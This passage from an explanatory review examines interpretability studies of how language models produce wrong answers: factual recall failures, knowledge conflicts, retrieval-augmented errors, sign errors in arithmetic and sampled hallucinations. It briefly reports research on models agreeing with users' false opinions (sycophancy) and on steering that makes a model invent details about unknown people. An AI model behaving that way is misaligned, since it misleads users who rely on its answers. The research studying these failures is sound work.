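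The ablation results also suggest that the two studies found different kinds of heads. Zeroing Pandey's shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, with factual accuracy almost unchanged, while zeroing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads lowered sycophancy. These opposite effects would be expected if Pandey's heads help the model resist a false opinion and Chen's heads carry the user's opinion. But it is hard to give Pandey's heads a single role, because the effect of ablating them varied across models. Zeroing them in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points, and replacing their outputs with averages had no clear effect in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

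Heads that take part in two tasks may pass on different content in each. Pandey found that heads at the same positions also respond to opinions on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but the direction they write for those opinions is almost unrelated to the one for factual errors. Overlapping heads therefore don't show that sycophancy and lying use the same signal.

The two accounts can both be partly right. Some of a model's heads could encode that the user prefers hydrogen, while others encode that hydrogen is wrong. Adding a prompt in which the user gives a correct opinion to Chen and colleagues' design would help separate the two accounts. Heads that carry the user's choice should respond to either opinion, whereas heads that detect a false claim should respond mainly to the wrong one.

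## When a model misremembers a fact, where does the wrong answer come from?

When a model answers "Sydney" to a plain question about Australia's capital, the wrong answer is not in the prompt, so researchers cannot trace it from there as they can when a false passage or a user's opinion misleads the model. They have instead worked out the steps by which a model recalls a fact correctly, and then looked for the step that fails.

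### How recall works when it succeeds

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, the 48-layer GPT-2 and GPT-J. One was "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at its last token, here "Music".
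2. Attention brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the matching attribute at the subject's position, and write it to the last token.

Blocking the last token's attention to chosen earlier tokens, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, shows when information from those tokens reaches it. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at lower layers, so the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attribute does.

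The evidence for the first step comes from the logit lens and ablation. At the subject's last token, Geva and colleagues took the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share rose through the layers to nearly half. They then zeroed MLP and attention outputs separately and identified the early MLPs as the main source of these attributes, whereas Meng and colleagues' causal tracing had highlighted MLPs in the middle layers.

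The state at the subject's position also contains wrong candidates. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", along with "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models complete correctly, so candidates like these don't necessarily lead to an error. If a model did place Sukarno in Bangkok, finding "Bangkok" at his name would not show that the error came from that position.

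They found that attention heads extracted the attribute this way in about 70% of predictions. The account therefore does not explain a substantial minority of correct answers, and it does not directly explain wrong ones.

### Two proposed failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, appear to have been the first to apply causal mediation analysis directly to false recall. (This is not the Yu who studied false claims about Poland's capital.) They used fill-in-the-blank prompts from the ParaRel dataset that Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-J or GPT-2 XL completed wrongly. For example, a model completes "Toulouse is the twin city of" with "Paris" instead of Bologna, Chongqing or Atlanta. In another case, a model should connect the company Orica with Australia but answers "January".

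They compared three runs:

1. The model processes the prompt and prefers the wrong answer. The researchers save its internal states.
2. They add random noise to the prompt's embeddings, and keep only noise that makes the wrong answer lose ground to the right one.
3. They repeat the noised run, but copy in one state from the first run.

Their measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

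$$y = \log \frac{p(\text{wrong answer})}{p(\text{right answer})}$$

The effect of a state is the rise in $y$ from the second run to the third. A large rise means that copying the state brings back the preference for the wrong answer, so this is a damaging patch.

Two groups of states had the largest effects. One was the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens in the lower layers, and the other was the attention and MLP outputs at the prompt's last token in the upper layers. Yu and colleagues classified each error by which group had the stronger average effect. Of Llama-2's roughly 6,100 errors, 31.9% were "early-site" and 68.1% "late-site". They interpret early-site errors as failures to retrieve useful knowledge about the subject, as with Orica. In late-site errors, the model retrieves such knowledge but fails to select the right answer from it, as with Toulouse.

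### What the noise can and can't show

The patching results are weaker evidence for these two failures than they appear, because random noise adds no information about which cities are twinned with Toulouse. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 30% and "Atlanta" 3%, so $y$ is about 2.3. If noise lowers both to 1%, $y$ falls to 0. The noised run then counts as an improvement, even though the right answer, "Atlanta", has become less likely.

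The noise also scrambles the subject. Copying an undamaged state back into the noised run therefore restores information about what the subject is, and the model returns to its usual answer, which is wrong for these prompts. Meng and colleagues used almost the same procedure on prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and found similar early and late regions. We should therefore expect to find both regions whether or not the components there malfunctioned. Yu and colleagues reasonably interpret the similarity as confirmation that the same pipeline handles correct and false recall, but the similarity doesn't locate a fault in that pipeline.

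The case for two distinct failures rests more on measurements of each component's output. Yu and colleagues multiplied these outputs by the unembedding vector of the right answer, much as in direct logit attribution. By this measure, the lower MLPs supported the right answer about as much in late-site errors as when the model was correct, but much less in early-site errors. Upper-layer attention supported the right answer less in both kinds of error than when the model was correct.

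These readings are correlational and track the right answer, so they suggest where the model lost that answer but not how "Paris" replaced it. Yu and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the input embeddings. In Llama-2's late-site errors, the subject's embedding was much more closely aligned with the wrong answer's embedding than with the right answer's (average inner products of 2.03 and 0.88). In early-site errors, both associations were weaker, at 0.85 and 0.40.

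Toulouse and Paris are both French cities, so the state at "Toulouse" can contain "Paris" without encoding anything false. The false claim that the two are twinned arises when the model selects "Paris" in answer to a question about twin cities. If the late-site account is right, the model produces this error late, from a harmless association, much as Gemma stopped at "Florida" when it should have gone on to "Tallahassee". On the early-site account, the error arises because the model never retrieves the correct fact.

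Yu and colleagues' definition of an answer creates another difficulty. They considered only capitalised tokens and took the most probable one as the model's answer, even if an ordinary word such as "the" was more probable. Some of the recorded errors, perhaps including "January", may therefore be words that the model would not have produced next.

### What changed in the second version

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) revised the study in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They replaced GPT-2 XL with Pythia-6.9B, used about 80,000 queries, and classified the errors with the logit lens instead of patching. If no MLP output at the subject's last token ranked the right answer in the top 1% of the vocabulary, they called the error an enrichment hallucination. Otherwise, they called it an extraction hallucination. For Llama-2, an answer ranked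 300th out of 32,000 tokens would therefore count as retrieved.

By this measure, extraction hallucinations made up 77.9% of the errors in Llama-2 and 69.8% in Pythia, but only 32.7% in GPT-J. The claim that models usually store the correct answer but fail to select it therefore does not hold in general.

The new classification removes a circularity in the first version, which defined early-site errors as those with larger effects in the lower layers. In the second version, Yu and colleagues classified the errors with the lens before patching, so the patching was a separate check. It gave a similar division, with lower MLPs mattering most in enrichment hallucinations and upper attention in extraction hallucinations.

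The paper's account of the patching is inconsistent, because it describes copying states from the wrong run into the noised run but interprets the effect as the improvement from copying in the other direction. It also keeps noised runs with $y$ below 1 and calls them truthful, although the right answer is more probable only when $y$ is below 0. At $y = 0.9$, the wrong answer is still about two and a half times as probable as the right one.

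The first version attributes late failures to upper-layer attention and MLPs, while the second mentions only attention. This change doesn't seem to reflect a new finding about the MLPs, because Yu and colleagues' revised patching analysis measured MLP outputs only at the subject's last token and attention outputs only at the prompt's last token. The results could not have shown an upper-layer MLP acting at the end of the prompt, as the first version describes.

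They also trained models to favour the right answer in the outputs of selected MLP and attention layers. After this training, Llama-2 correctly answered 47.6% of reworded questions that it had originally got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. These layers are evidently useful places to correct errors, but a correction can work even if the error arose elsewhere.

### Two learned answers in competition

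A model may also have learned both a right answer and a wrong one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by generating short biographies of 2,000 invented people and giving 1,000 of them a second biography that named a different university or employer. They trained GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on all the biographies, and trained a clean copy of each model on only the first biographies.

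Measured with the logit lens, certainty about an answer rose at the same rate in both versions of GPT-2 XL until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept rising in the clean version but fell in the conflicted one. Pham and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the final layers, but the lens shows only that it becomes readable there. The two answers could have been competing earlier in another form.

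They then took cases where the conflicted model gave the second biography's answer and patched in an attention layer's output at the last token from the clean model, which had seen only the first biography. The most effective layers were among the last few in every model. Patching a single layer changed the answer to the first biography's in 21% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 59% to 67% in the other three models. This is causal evidence that late attention affects the outcome, but the clean model's output may already contain the first biography's answer. Pham and colleagues left MLPs largely unexamined and patched only the last token, so they could not have detected an earlier conflict at the person's name.

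An ablation gives better evidence of a contest between the two answers. It doesn't supply the other answer, so if the model switches to that answer, it must already have been available in the model. For each person, the researchers identified the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer, discarded those that contributed strongly to both, and zeroed the remaining heads that supported the model's current answer. The model switched to the other biography's answer in 67% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 82% in Qwen3-4B, 84% in Llama-3.2-1B and 99% in OPT-2.7B.

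Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with real subjects from DynamicQA, a dataset that includes disputed facts and facts that change over time, and trained the models on conflicting versions of the facts. The same ablation was less effective here, changing the answer in only 20% to 51% of cases. Fewer heads supported just one answer, perhaps because these names had already appeared in many other training texts.

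The researchers also found little sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts. When they patched only the heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people, they changed 5% of answers in GPT-2 XL and at most 52% in the other models. They suggest that separate sets of components retrieve each fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

The experiment shows how two memories can compete without any component marking one as an error. It doesn't compare a true memory with a false one, because neither answer about an invented person is factually true. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" compete in the same way, an ordinary recall mechanism could carry the false answer to the last token, and the model could output it because its signal is stronger.

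### A layer of commitment

Pham and colleagues locate the conflict near the output. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, argue that errors develop more gradually, as the residual stream drifts towards concepts that often occurred together in training. Most of their evidence comes from ambiguous words, but they apply the same explanation to misidentified people. In one example, the prompt describes the entrepreneur Elon Ganor, but the model strongly favours "Elon Musk".

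At each layer, they build a graph of related concepts as follows:

1. Apply the unembedding to the residual stream at the last token, as in the logit lens.
2. Keep a small number of the highest-scoring words as the graph's nodes.
3. For each word $v$, find the prompt token whose state at that layer most favours $v$.
4. Replace that prompt token with an unrelated one, run the model again, and measure how much the probability of every other word $w$ falls.

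The fall in step 4 gives the strength of the arrow from $v$ to $w$:

$$\Omega(v \Rightarrow w) = P(w \mid \text{original prompt}) - P(w \mid \text{prompt with } v\text{'s token replaced})$$

Bhatia and colleagues call this causal tracing, but they change the prompt rather than intervening on the internal states. The arrow from "river" to "money" would measure how the prompt token linked with "river" affects the final probability of "money", not whether an internal representation of "river" affects one of "money". If "river" and "water" both trace back to the same prompt token, their arrows to "money" have the same strength by definition.

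To find when an error develops, they sort the words in each graph into those that fit the intended meaning and those that fit the competing one. The contextual alignment score is the first group's share of the total alignment with the residual stream. In their main example, Qwen3-0.6B reads "bank" in the financial sense although the prompt mentions a river. Financial words gradually replace river-related ones in the later layers, and the score falls.

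After the score has dropped below 0.8, the commitment layer is the first layer from which the score stays below a fixed threshold through all remaining layers. Bhatia and colleagues take this to mean that the model has locked into the wrong interpretation, but the measure only describes the scores recorded in a finished run. To show that the model could no longer recover, they would have to restore river-related content after that layer and find that the answer stayed wrong.

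Across their examples, lower scores in the final layer went with higher hallucination rates (correlation −0.863). This is expected, because the model computes its answer from that layer's state. A low score several layers earlier would be more informative, especially if a patch there prevented the error. The method provides evidence for the reading test, since the competing meaning appears in successive layers, and its arrows show that certain prompt tokens matter. Neither result establishes that one layer passes the wrong meaning to the next.

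### True text that doesn't get through

A model can also produce a false statement from memory even when the prompt contains the right information, the reverse of the earlier case in which a false passage overrode a remembered fact. This can happen in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in Llama-2-7B-chat, using responses that people had checked for unsupported or contradictory statements. They scored each attention head by how closely the generated text resembled the document tokens the head attended to most. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher scores in truthful responses. The heads most associated with truthful responses also tended to be copying heads, whose weights favour repeating the token they read.

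Sun and colleagues scored each MLP by how much it changed the logit-lens reading. Late MLPs had higher scores when the response contained an error. They conclude that these MLPs add too much remembered content, while the copying heads bring in too little of the document. However, the score doesn't show what an MLP added, so a large change could come from a false memory, a true memory or an adjustment to the grammar.

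The main interventions used truthful responses. One replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random values, and another made the outputs of five late MLPs ten times as strong. Both disturbed the model's predictions of the truthful text more than the same treatment of nearby components did. This shows that copying heads help produce truthful text and that overactive MLPs can disrupt it, but not that either caused the errors in the original responses.

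To test the errors more directly, researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late MLPs whenever a detector indicated a likely hallucination. GPT-4o compared the responses and rated the adjusted models more truthful overall. Because the researchers changed both the heads and the MLPs at once, the result doesn't show whether the false memory was too strong or the document content was too weak.

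The model usually attended to the true passage. Sun and colleagues selected the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote a false statement, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage revealed the conflict. It did in 77.5% of cases. They infer that the model usually loses the information after a head has attended to it, possibly because other heads suppress copying. But a head can attend to the right position and still copy something unhelpful. Patching the copied content into a later layer would test whether the true information had arrived and then been lost.

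This account therefore combines two possible causes of error. Remembered content may override what the document says, and the model may fail to pass on the correct information from the document. If late MLPs add the false content, it enters near the output, and earlier layers need not have carried it.

### A refusal that doesn't happen

Some false answers may occur because the model fails to output "I don't know" when it can't retrieve the right answer.

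*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports directions in a model's internal states that indicate whether it recognises the name of an entity, such as an athlete or a film. The researchers found them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an internal state down into a small number of active features. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about people or things it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

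The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training used an existing ability to recognise names. The directions also disrupted the attention of later heads that normally move an entity's attributes to the last token. They can therefore affect both whether the model refuses and the extraction step in Geva and colleagues' account.

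The "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suppress its default refusal to answer, could cause errors when the model recognizes a name but knows little about the person. Suppose a minor footballer appears in the training data only in team lists. The name may appear often enough to activate a known-entity feature, even though the model never learned where the player was born. With the refusal suppressed, the model would name a plausible city.

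The steering results are causal, but they don't show how many ordinary false answers arise this way. A more direct test would take half-familiar names that already produce errors and set the known-entity feature to the value it has for a completely unknown name. If the model then refused to answer, the feature would have been necessary for the false answer.

The feature may correctly mark the name as familiar, since the model has seen it before. The wrong city must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the nationality that the player's name suggests. To find its source, a researcher would have to compare two half-familiar names that lead to different wrong cities and patch the states that differ between them.

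## Is a wrong step in a calculation inherited from earlier layers or written on the spot?

A calculation can go wrong at a single token. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one of them, Qwen-2.5-72B computes the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. The standard method is to split the matrix into four smaller ones and combine their determinants, with signs that alternate: plus, minus, plus, minus. The model wrote

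$$-3\det(A_{11}) - (-4)\det(A_{12}) - (-4)\det(A_{13}) - (-3)\det(A_{14})$$

The sign before the third term should be a plus. The third smaller determinant is 30, and its term should contribute −120. The sign error made it +120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83.

The right sign depends only on which term comes next, not on the numbers in the matrix. The error is inherited if earlier layers miscount the terms and late layers then write the minus that would be right for a fourth term. It is written on the spot if the count is right but late layers write a minus anyway.

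### Replaying the model's own solution

Agarwal and colleagues collected errors from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters: Phi-4, Mistral-Small, Gemma-3, Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5. Their second task was integration by parts, a rule of calculus that brings in a new minus sign every time one applies it:

$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$$

To study an error, they gave the model its own solution up to the token just before the wrong sign, then read or changed internal states at that position only. They did the same at comparable signs in correct solutions, for a total of 1,528 errors and 1,725 correct signs.

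Agarwal and colleagues used a first batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers and the direction to test, then ran the tests on 2,253 new cases. For each model, they fixed their predictions and pass marks before measuring anything on the new cases. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 met their pass mark. The five models are not fully independent tests, though, because results from earlier models were used to set the pass marks for later ones.

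### When the written sign takes the lead

They applied the logit lens at every layer and tracked the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign. In most of the models, the median lead stays near or below zero through the middle layers and rises steeply in the last quarter of the network. Qwen's correct determinant signs are an extreme case. Three quarters of the way through the network, their median lead is −6.3, so the opposite sign usually has the higher logit. The median lead stays positive only from layer 74 of 80.

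The lead peaked in the last quarter in 72% to 97% of determinant errors and 70% to 100% of integration errors, depending on the model. It peaked about as late when the sign was correct, except in Gemma's determinants. On 48 plain subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right, it peaked in the last quarter every time in four of the five models. So these models usually write signs late, whether right or wrong.

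These percentages cover only errors in which the written sign led by at least 2 logits at the final layer, because the lens can't locate a decision it barely detects. That left 703 of the 1,080 determinant errors. The exclusion matters for some models. For Qwen, 80% of confirmed determinant errors peaked late, compared with 61% of all held-out determinant errors.

Agarwal and colleagues count 26 of the 703 errors (3.7%) as genuinely early, meaning that the lead both peaked and turned positive for good before the last quarter of the layers. Sixteen of these come from Gemma, where layers 5 to 13 seem to copy minus signs from the text the model has just written. They are the best candidates for a sign that the model carries from layer to layer, but nobody has tested whether later layers use the early signal. Another 28 early peaks, all in Qwen, were misleading because the token before the sign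 is usually a closing bracket, whose embedding favours minus by 4.87 logits before any layer has run. That preference disappears in the middle layers.

The figure of 26 understates how often the written sign is ahead early, because it includes only errors whose lead peaks early. A lead that appears halfway through the network and keeps growing counts as late. Phi's median lead on its 198 confirmed determinant errors was already 4.2 logits at the halfway point and 11.9 at three quarters. The written sign was therefore clearly ahead by the middle of the network in at least half of these errors, but only six peaked early.

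### Layers that push minus and layers that amplify

Using direct logit attribution, Agarwal and colleagues found a few late MLPs in most models that contribute heavily to the written sign. They separated cases in which the model wrote a plus from those in which it wrote a minus, and found two kinds of layer:

- **Stamps** push towards minus whichever sign the model writes. Layers 75 and 78 in Qwen do this even when the model correctly writes a plus. In those cases layer 77 pushes the other way and helps the plus to win.
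- **Amplifiers** push towards whichever sign the model writes. Llama's layer 79 adds 2.99 logits on average to a wrong plus and 1.13 to a wrong minus.

The same layer can do either. Gemma's layer 58 writes the error itself when the model gets a determinant wrong, but it strengthens an answer already present in earlier layers when the model gets a determinant right or works on an integral.

The same layers write both correct and incorrect signs, so the models don't seem to have a separate mechanism for errors. Experiments with false worked examples led to a similar conclusion, because the heads that copy false labels would copy true ones in the same way.

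Stamps may help explain why wrong minus signs outnumber wrong plus signs by 1,037 to 491, although Gemma shows the reverse. The researchers suggest that models learn to favour minus from written mathematics, which puts a sign on negative results but usually not on positive ones. They haven't measured this in training text, but Qwen's layer 78 already pushed towards minus in the base model, before any training on instructions. A preference for minus can't explain every sign error. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that models often compute the right size of a negative result but leave out the minus sign, even though simple probes on the final layer could tell negative results from positive ones almost perfectly.

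A stamp comes close to writing the error on the spot, because it adds a minus regardless of the problem. An amplifier strengthens a sign that is already ahead, so if Llama's layer 79 is an amplifier, an earlier layer must have put that sign ahead, perhaps only a few layers before. Late stamping only partly explains Qwen's errors, because the stamps are also active when the model gets a plus right. An error therefore depends on whether layer 77 counteracts them strongly enough. To do that reliably, layer 77 must receive information about the correct sign, which may come from much earlier layers.

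### Removing the push

To test whether these layers matter, Agarwal and colleagues removed the part of their output that favours one sign over the other. (One appendix describes the procedure this way, and another says that they replaced the whole output with an average.)

In Llama's held-out integration errors, removing this part from five layers together cut the wrong sign's lead from 14.61 logits to 7.52. The best single layer cut it by 3.46, and random sets of five layers cut it by 0.29 on average. In Qwen's determinant errors, the five chosen layers cut the lead by 2.52 and the best single layer by 0.46. Several layers therefore push toward the wrong sign, and self-repair may also hide the effect of removing this part from only one layer. However, the sign changed in only one of Llama's 21 integration errors, because the wrong sign usually kept a smaller lead.

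In Mistral and Phi, even removing the chosen layers together had very little effect. On determinant calculations in Phi, removing random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70 logits, compared with 0.19 for removing the chosen set.

In the held-out errors that Agarwal and colleagues tested, removing a single attention head lowered the lead by at most 0.45 logits, although one head in Gemma lowered it by 1.01 in the first batch of integration errors. They conclude that attention does not carry the error. The experiment does not establish this, because they removed only late heads, and only their output at the position before the sign. A head in a middle layer could still have carried a wrong count over from an earlier term.

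### Reversing the push

The main intervention uses a direction that separates the two signs. It is the difference between their unembedding vectors, adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled to length 1:

$$d = W_U[-] - W_U[+], \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Agarwal and colleagues then changed the output $h$ of the MLPs in two late layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

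With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the output's component along the direction. Most of the reported results use $\alpha = 3$, which leaves −2 times the original component, so a layer that pushed towards minus now pushes towards plus twice as hard.

The table shows how many minus signs this changed, combining the first batch with the held-out cases.

| Model | Wrong minus, determinants | Wrong minus, integrals | Right minus, determinants | Right minus, integrals |
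|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 | 64 of 175 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 | 86 of 114 |
| Phi | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 50 |

The intervention changed 13 of Llama's 14 held-out integration errors. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across all models and both tasks.

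The random control shows that not just any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, but it is weaker evidence about where the error began. The chosen direction comes from the logits of plus and minus, so pushing along it just before the output changes their difference almost by construction, while a random direction has no particular connection with either sign. The result shows that late layers can control the sign, which would be true even if they had inherited the error from earlier layers.

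The last two columns show that the direction separates minus signs from plus signs rather than wrong signs from right ones. In Llama, the intervention that corrected wrong minus signs also changed 131 of 138 right minus signs on determinants, but none of the 72 right plus signs. It also changed 29 of 68 wrong plus signs, because the formula reverses a push toward either sign.

### Finding a decision without being able to change it

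Phi's errors peak late more consistently than any other model's, in 97% of determinant and 100% of integration cases, yet the intervention affects Phi the least. Locating a decision therefore doesn't mean one can change it there, which is the study's main conclusion.

Two measurements help explain why the intervention with $\alpha = 3$ did not change Phi's wrong signs. In the first batch of determinant errors, Phi's wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, compared with about 7.5 or less in the other models, and the intervention roughly halved this lead. Phi's MLP push also comes from about 15 late MLPs, and the two that were targeted supply only 19% of it. A much stronger intervention, with $\alpha = 12$ at layer 37, changed 12 of 57 errors.

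Agarwal and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that amplifiers resist this intervention and stamps do not. The intervention changed 35% of wrong minus signs on determinants and 81% on integrals in Llama, which has the clearest amplifier, but only 28% and 37% in Qwen, which has the clearest stamps. The size of the lead and the number of layers involved seem to explain the differences better.

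Two other studies tried to predict whether steering will work. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the model's response to a small trial intervention is the best predictor, and that knowing where the model represents something adds little. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how much steering strength each sparse autoencoder feature needs to produce a fixed change in behaviour. Features whose directions lie close to many others tended to need less. The strongest rank correlation was −0.546, so this geometry is useful for choosing a starting strength but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

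### Copying in right and wrong states

Agarwal and colleagues also used activation patching. They averaged a component's output over many correct runs and copied the average into the position before a wrong sign. This repaired almost nothing in Qwen, changing at most 3 of 99 errors at any layer. In Llama, copying the average into layer 79 changed 27 of 189 errors. When the researchers used only correct runs with the same written sign as the error, the number fell to 8.

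They take this as evidence that the states at these layers contain nothing specific to errors. But matching the signs makes a repair unlikely from the start. If the model has wrongly written a minus, the matched average comes from runs in which it rightly wrote a minus, so that average should support the minus. Averaging also blurs details specific to one case, such as which term the model has reached.

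The reverse experiment copies an average error state into a correct run. This almost never broke a right answer, contrary to the paper's summary. In Llama, the patches lowered the right sign's lead by up to 3.09 logits on determinants and 7.58 on integrals, but broke none of the 130 determinant answers or 47 integral answers. In Qwen, they broke none of 141 answers at the stamp layers and one of 123 right minus signs at layer 79. The summary's figure of 79 of 107 correct answers broken in Mistral comes from reversing the push along the sign direction, not from copying in an error state.

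### How models compute and check sums

Arithmetic results often appear in late layers. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied causal mediation analysis to arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. According to Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, that study and later work showed that the final MLPs compute the result.

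Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer is also present when a model gets a sum wrong. They gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems such as 652+185 and trained probes on the residual stream at the equals sign. In the last layers, one probe predicted the first digit of the model's upcoming answer and another predicted the first digit of the true answer. Both were right more than 90% of the time, although the model got half of the sums wrong.

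A probe might have learned to do the addition itself. The researchers argue that it apparently couldn't, because the two numbers being added were readable at layer 5 but the true answer became readable only much later. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since reading two numbers is easier than adding them. Their more cautious interpretation is that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the true answer which the model doesn't fully use. When the model was asked to redo steps that a probe had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones.

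A model can compute the right result in a layer too late for other parts of its computation to use. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to judge whether solutions such as "5+8=16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" were valid. The models relied heavily on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the two results match. When both results were 16, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of prompt pairs correctly, even though it could compute 5+8 correctly every time.

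The correct 13 becomes readable only in the higher layers, so a head in a middle layer can't use it. Bertolazzi and colleagues got around this by adding the layer 22 state at the first digit of the result to the layer 1 state at the second digit. Accuracy on the consistent errors improved by around 81%. This is good causal evidence that the higher layers contain information useful for catching the mistake, and that the model normally checks before that information is available.

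### Would an inherited slip be visible halfway?

Agarwal and colleagues infer from their logit lens readings that the models don't inherit the wrong sign from earlier layers, because an error computed earlier "would be visible mid-network". Phi's determinant errors count against the claim that nothing is visible there. A more basic problem is that the logit lens can miss content that isn't yet in output form, as it did with the early influence of a user's opinion.

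Suppose Qwen's middle layers wrongly represent the next term as the fourth. This error doesn't yet produce a preference for minus. If late MLPs then convert "fourth term" into a minus, the lens will show the sign appearing late, as it does in the study. By the four tests, the model would have carried a false cue up the layers and written the wrong sign late.

The false information could also be at another position, such as the index 12 in $\det(A_{12})$. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that models can do mental arithmetic by using a few middle layers to bring information from other tokens to the last one, where the meaningful computation happens in very late layers. Those were sums without written steps, so the results may not carry over to long solutions. Still, even when the computation happens late, the mistake could already be in the information it receives.

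Even a probe trained on the middle layers could miss the information if it looked for the wrong form. In the additions that Sun and colleagues studied, a probe that treated the digit as a value along a straight line did badly at every layer. One that projected the state $x$ onto a plane and read the digit $\hat{y}$ from an angle did well in the last layers:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

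A model could conceivably represent its place in a repeating pattern of signs in a similar way.

The original Qwen solution is weak evidence against a lasting miscount. After the wrong minus, the model wrote another minus before the fourth term, which was correct. If it had still been one term ahead, it should have written a plus there. But this one example doesn't rule out a brief miscount that the model corrected using the index it wrote next.

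Patching whole states between individual runs would be a better test. A researcher could take two runs with the same layout, one where the model is about to write a wrong minus before the third term and one where it is about to write the correct plus. They would copy the full residual stream at the token before the sign from the wrong run into the correct one, layer by layer. If the minus appeared only with patches in the last quarter of the layers, that would support late writing at this position. If a middle-layer patch produced the minus while the lens still showed no preference, the model must have inherited something that led to the error. Repeating the patch at earlier tokens could then show where it came from.

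The experiment would need two controls. Patching in a state from another correct third term should leave the plus in place, which would show that copying between different matrices isn't enough to cause the error. Patching in a state from a correct fourth term should produce a minus if the count passes through this position. If that second patch had no effect in the middle layers, failing to transfer the error there would be little evidence of whether the model had lost count.

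## What happens to an error once the model has written it down?

Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If the same internal states give some probability to both "Canberra" and "Sydney", one reply to a question can say "Canberra" and another "Sydney".

Once the model has written the wrong word, attention heads at every later position can read it. The error can therefore persist as text even if no internal state carried it before. It also affects the states computed at later positions, which the software normally stores and reuses. Replacing the states at "Sydney" but keeping the stored states of later words would remove only part of the error's influence.

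A written error can also persist because its cause remains. A model that has never learned the name "Canberra" will probably write "Sydney" again later in the reply, whether or not it attends to its earlier answer. This is the repeated production described earlier, but across a whole text.

### One prompt, two answers

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, compared right and wrong answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, gave to the same prompt. Akarlar randomly sampled 20 replies to each of 61 prompts and classified them by searching for expected right and wrong phrases. The model gave at least two right and two wrong answers to 27 of the prompts. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly, with Naypyidaw, in 3 samples and wrongly in 17, with answers such as Yangon. Prompts built on a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River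 flows through Europe," were the most likely to get both right and wrong answers.

To find when the right and wrong runs separate, Akarlar averaged the next-token probabilities over six runs of each kind and compared the two averages using the KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_x P_{\text{wrong}}(x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{wrong}}(x)}{P_{\text{right}}(x)}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical, as they were before the first token because the prompts were the same. Immediately after the first token, it exceeded 0.5 for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a right or wrong answer almost at once.

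The measurement does not show that either run is committed to anything. After the first token, the runs contain different text, so their predictions for the next word should differ anyway. The printed replies to the Amazon prompt both begin with "it", so whatever separated them came after the first word. One continues "it has a significant impact on local and regional climate", while the other eventually states that the Amazon does not flow through Europe.

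Even without patching, the sampling experiment shows that only the tokens sampled along the way can account for the runs' different endings, because the runs start from identical states. To test whether the first token determines if the answer is right, one could insert that token by hand, sample many continuations and count how many end up right.

### Is a wrong answer an attractor?

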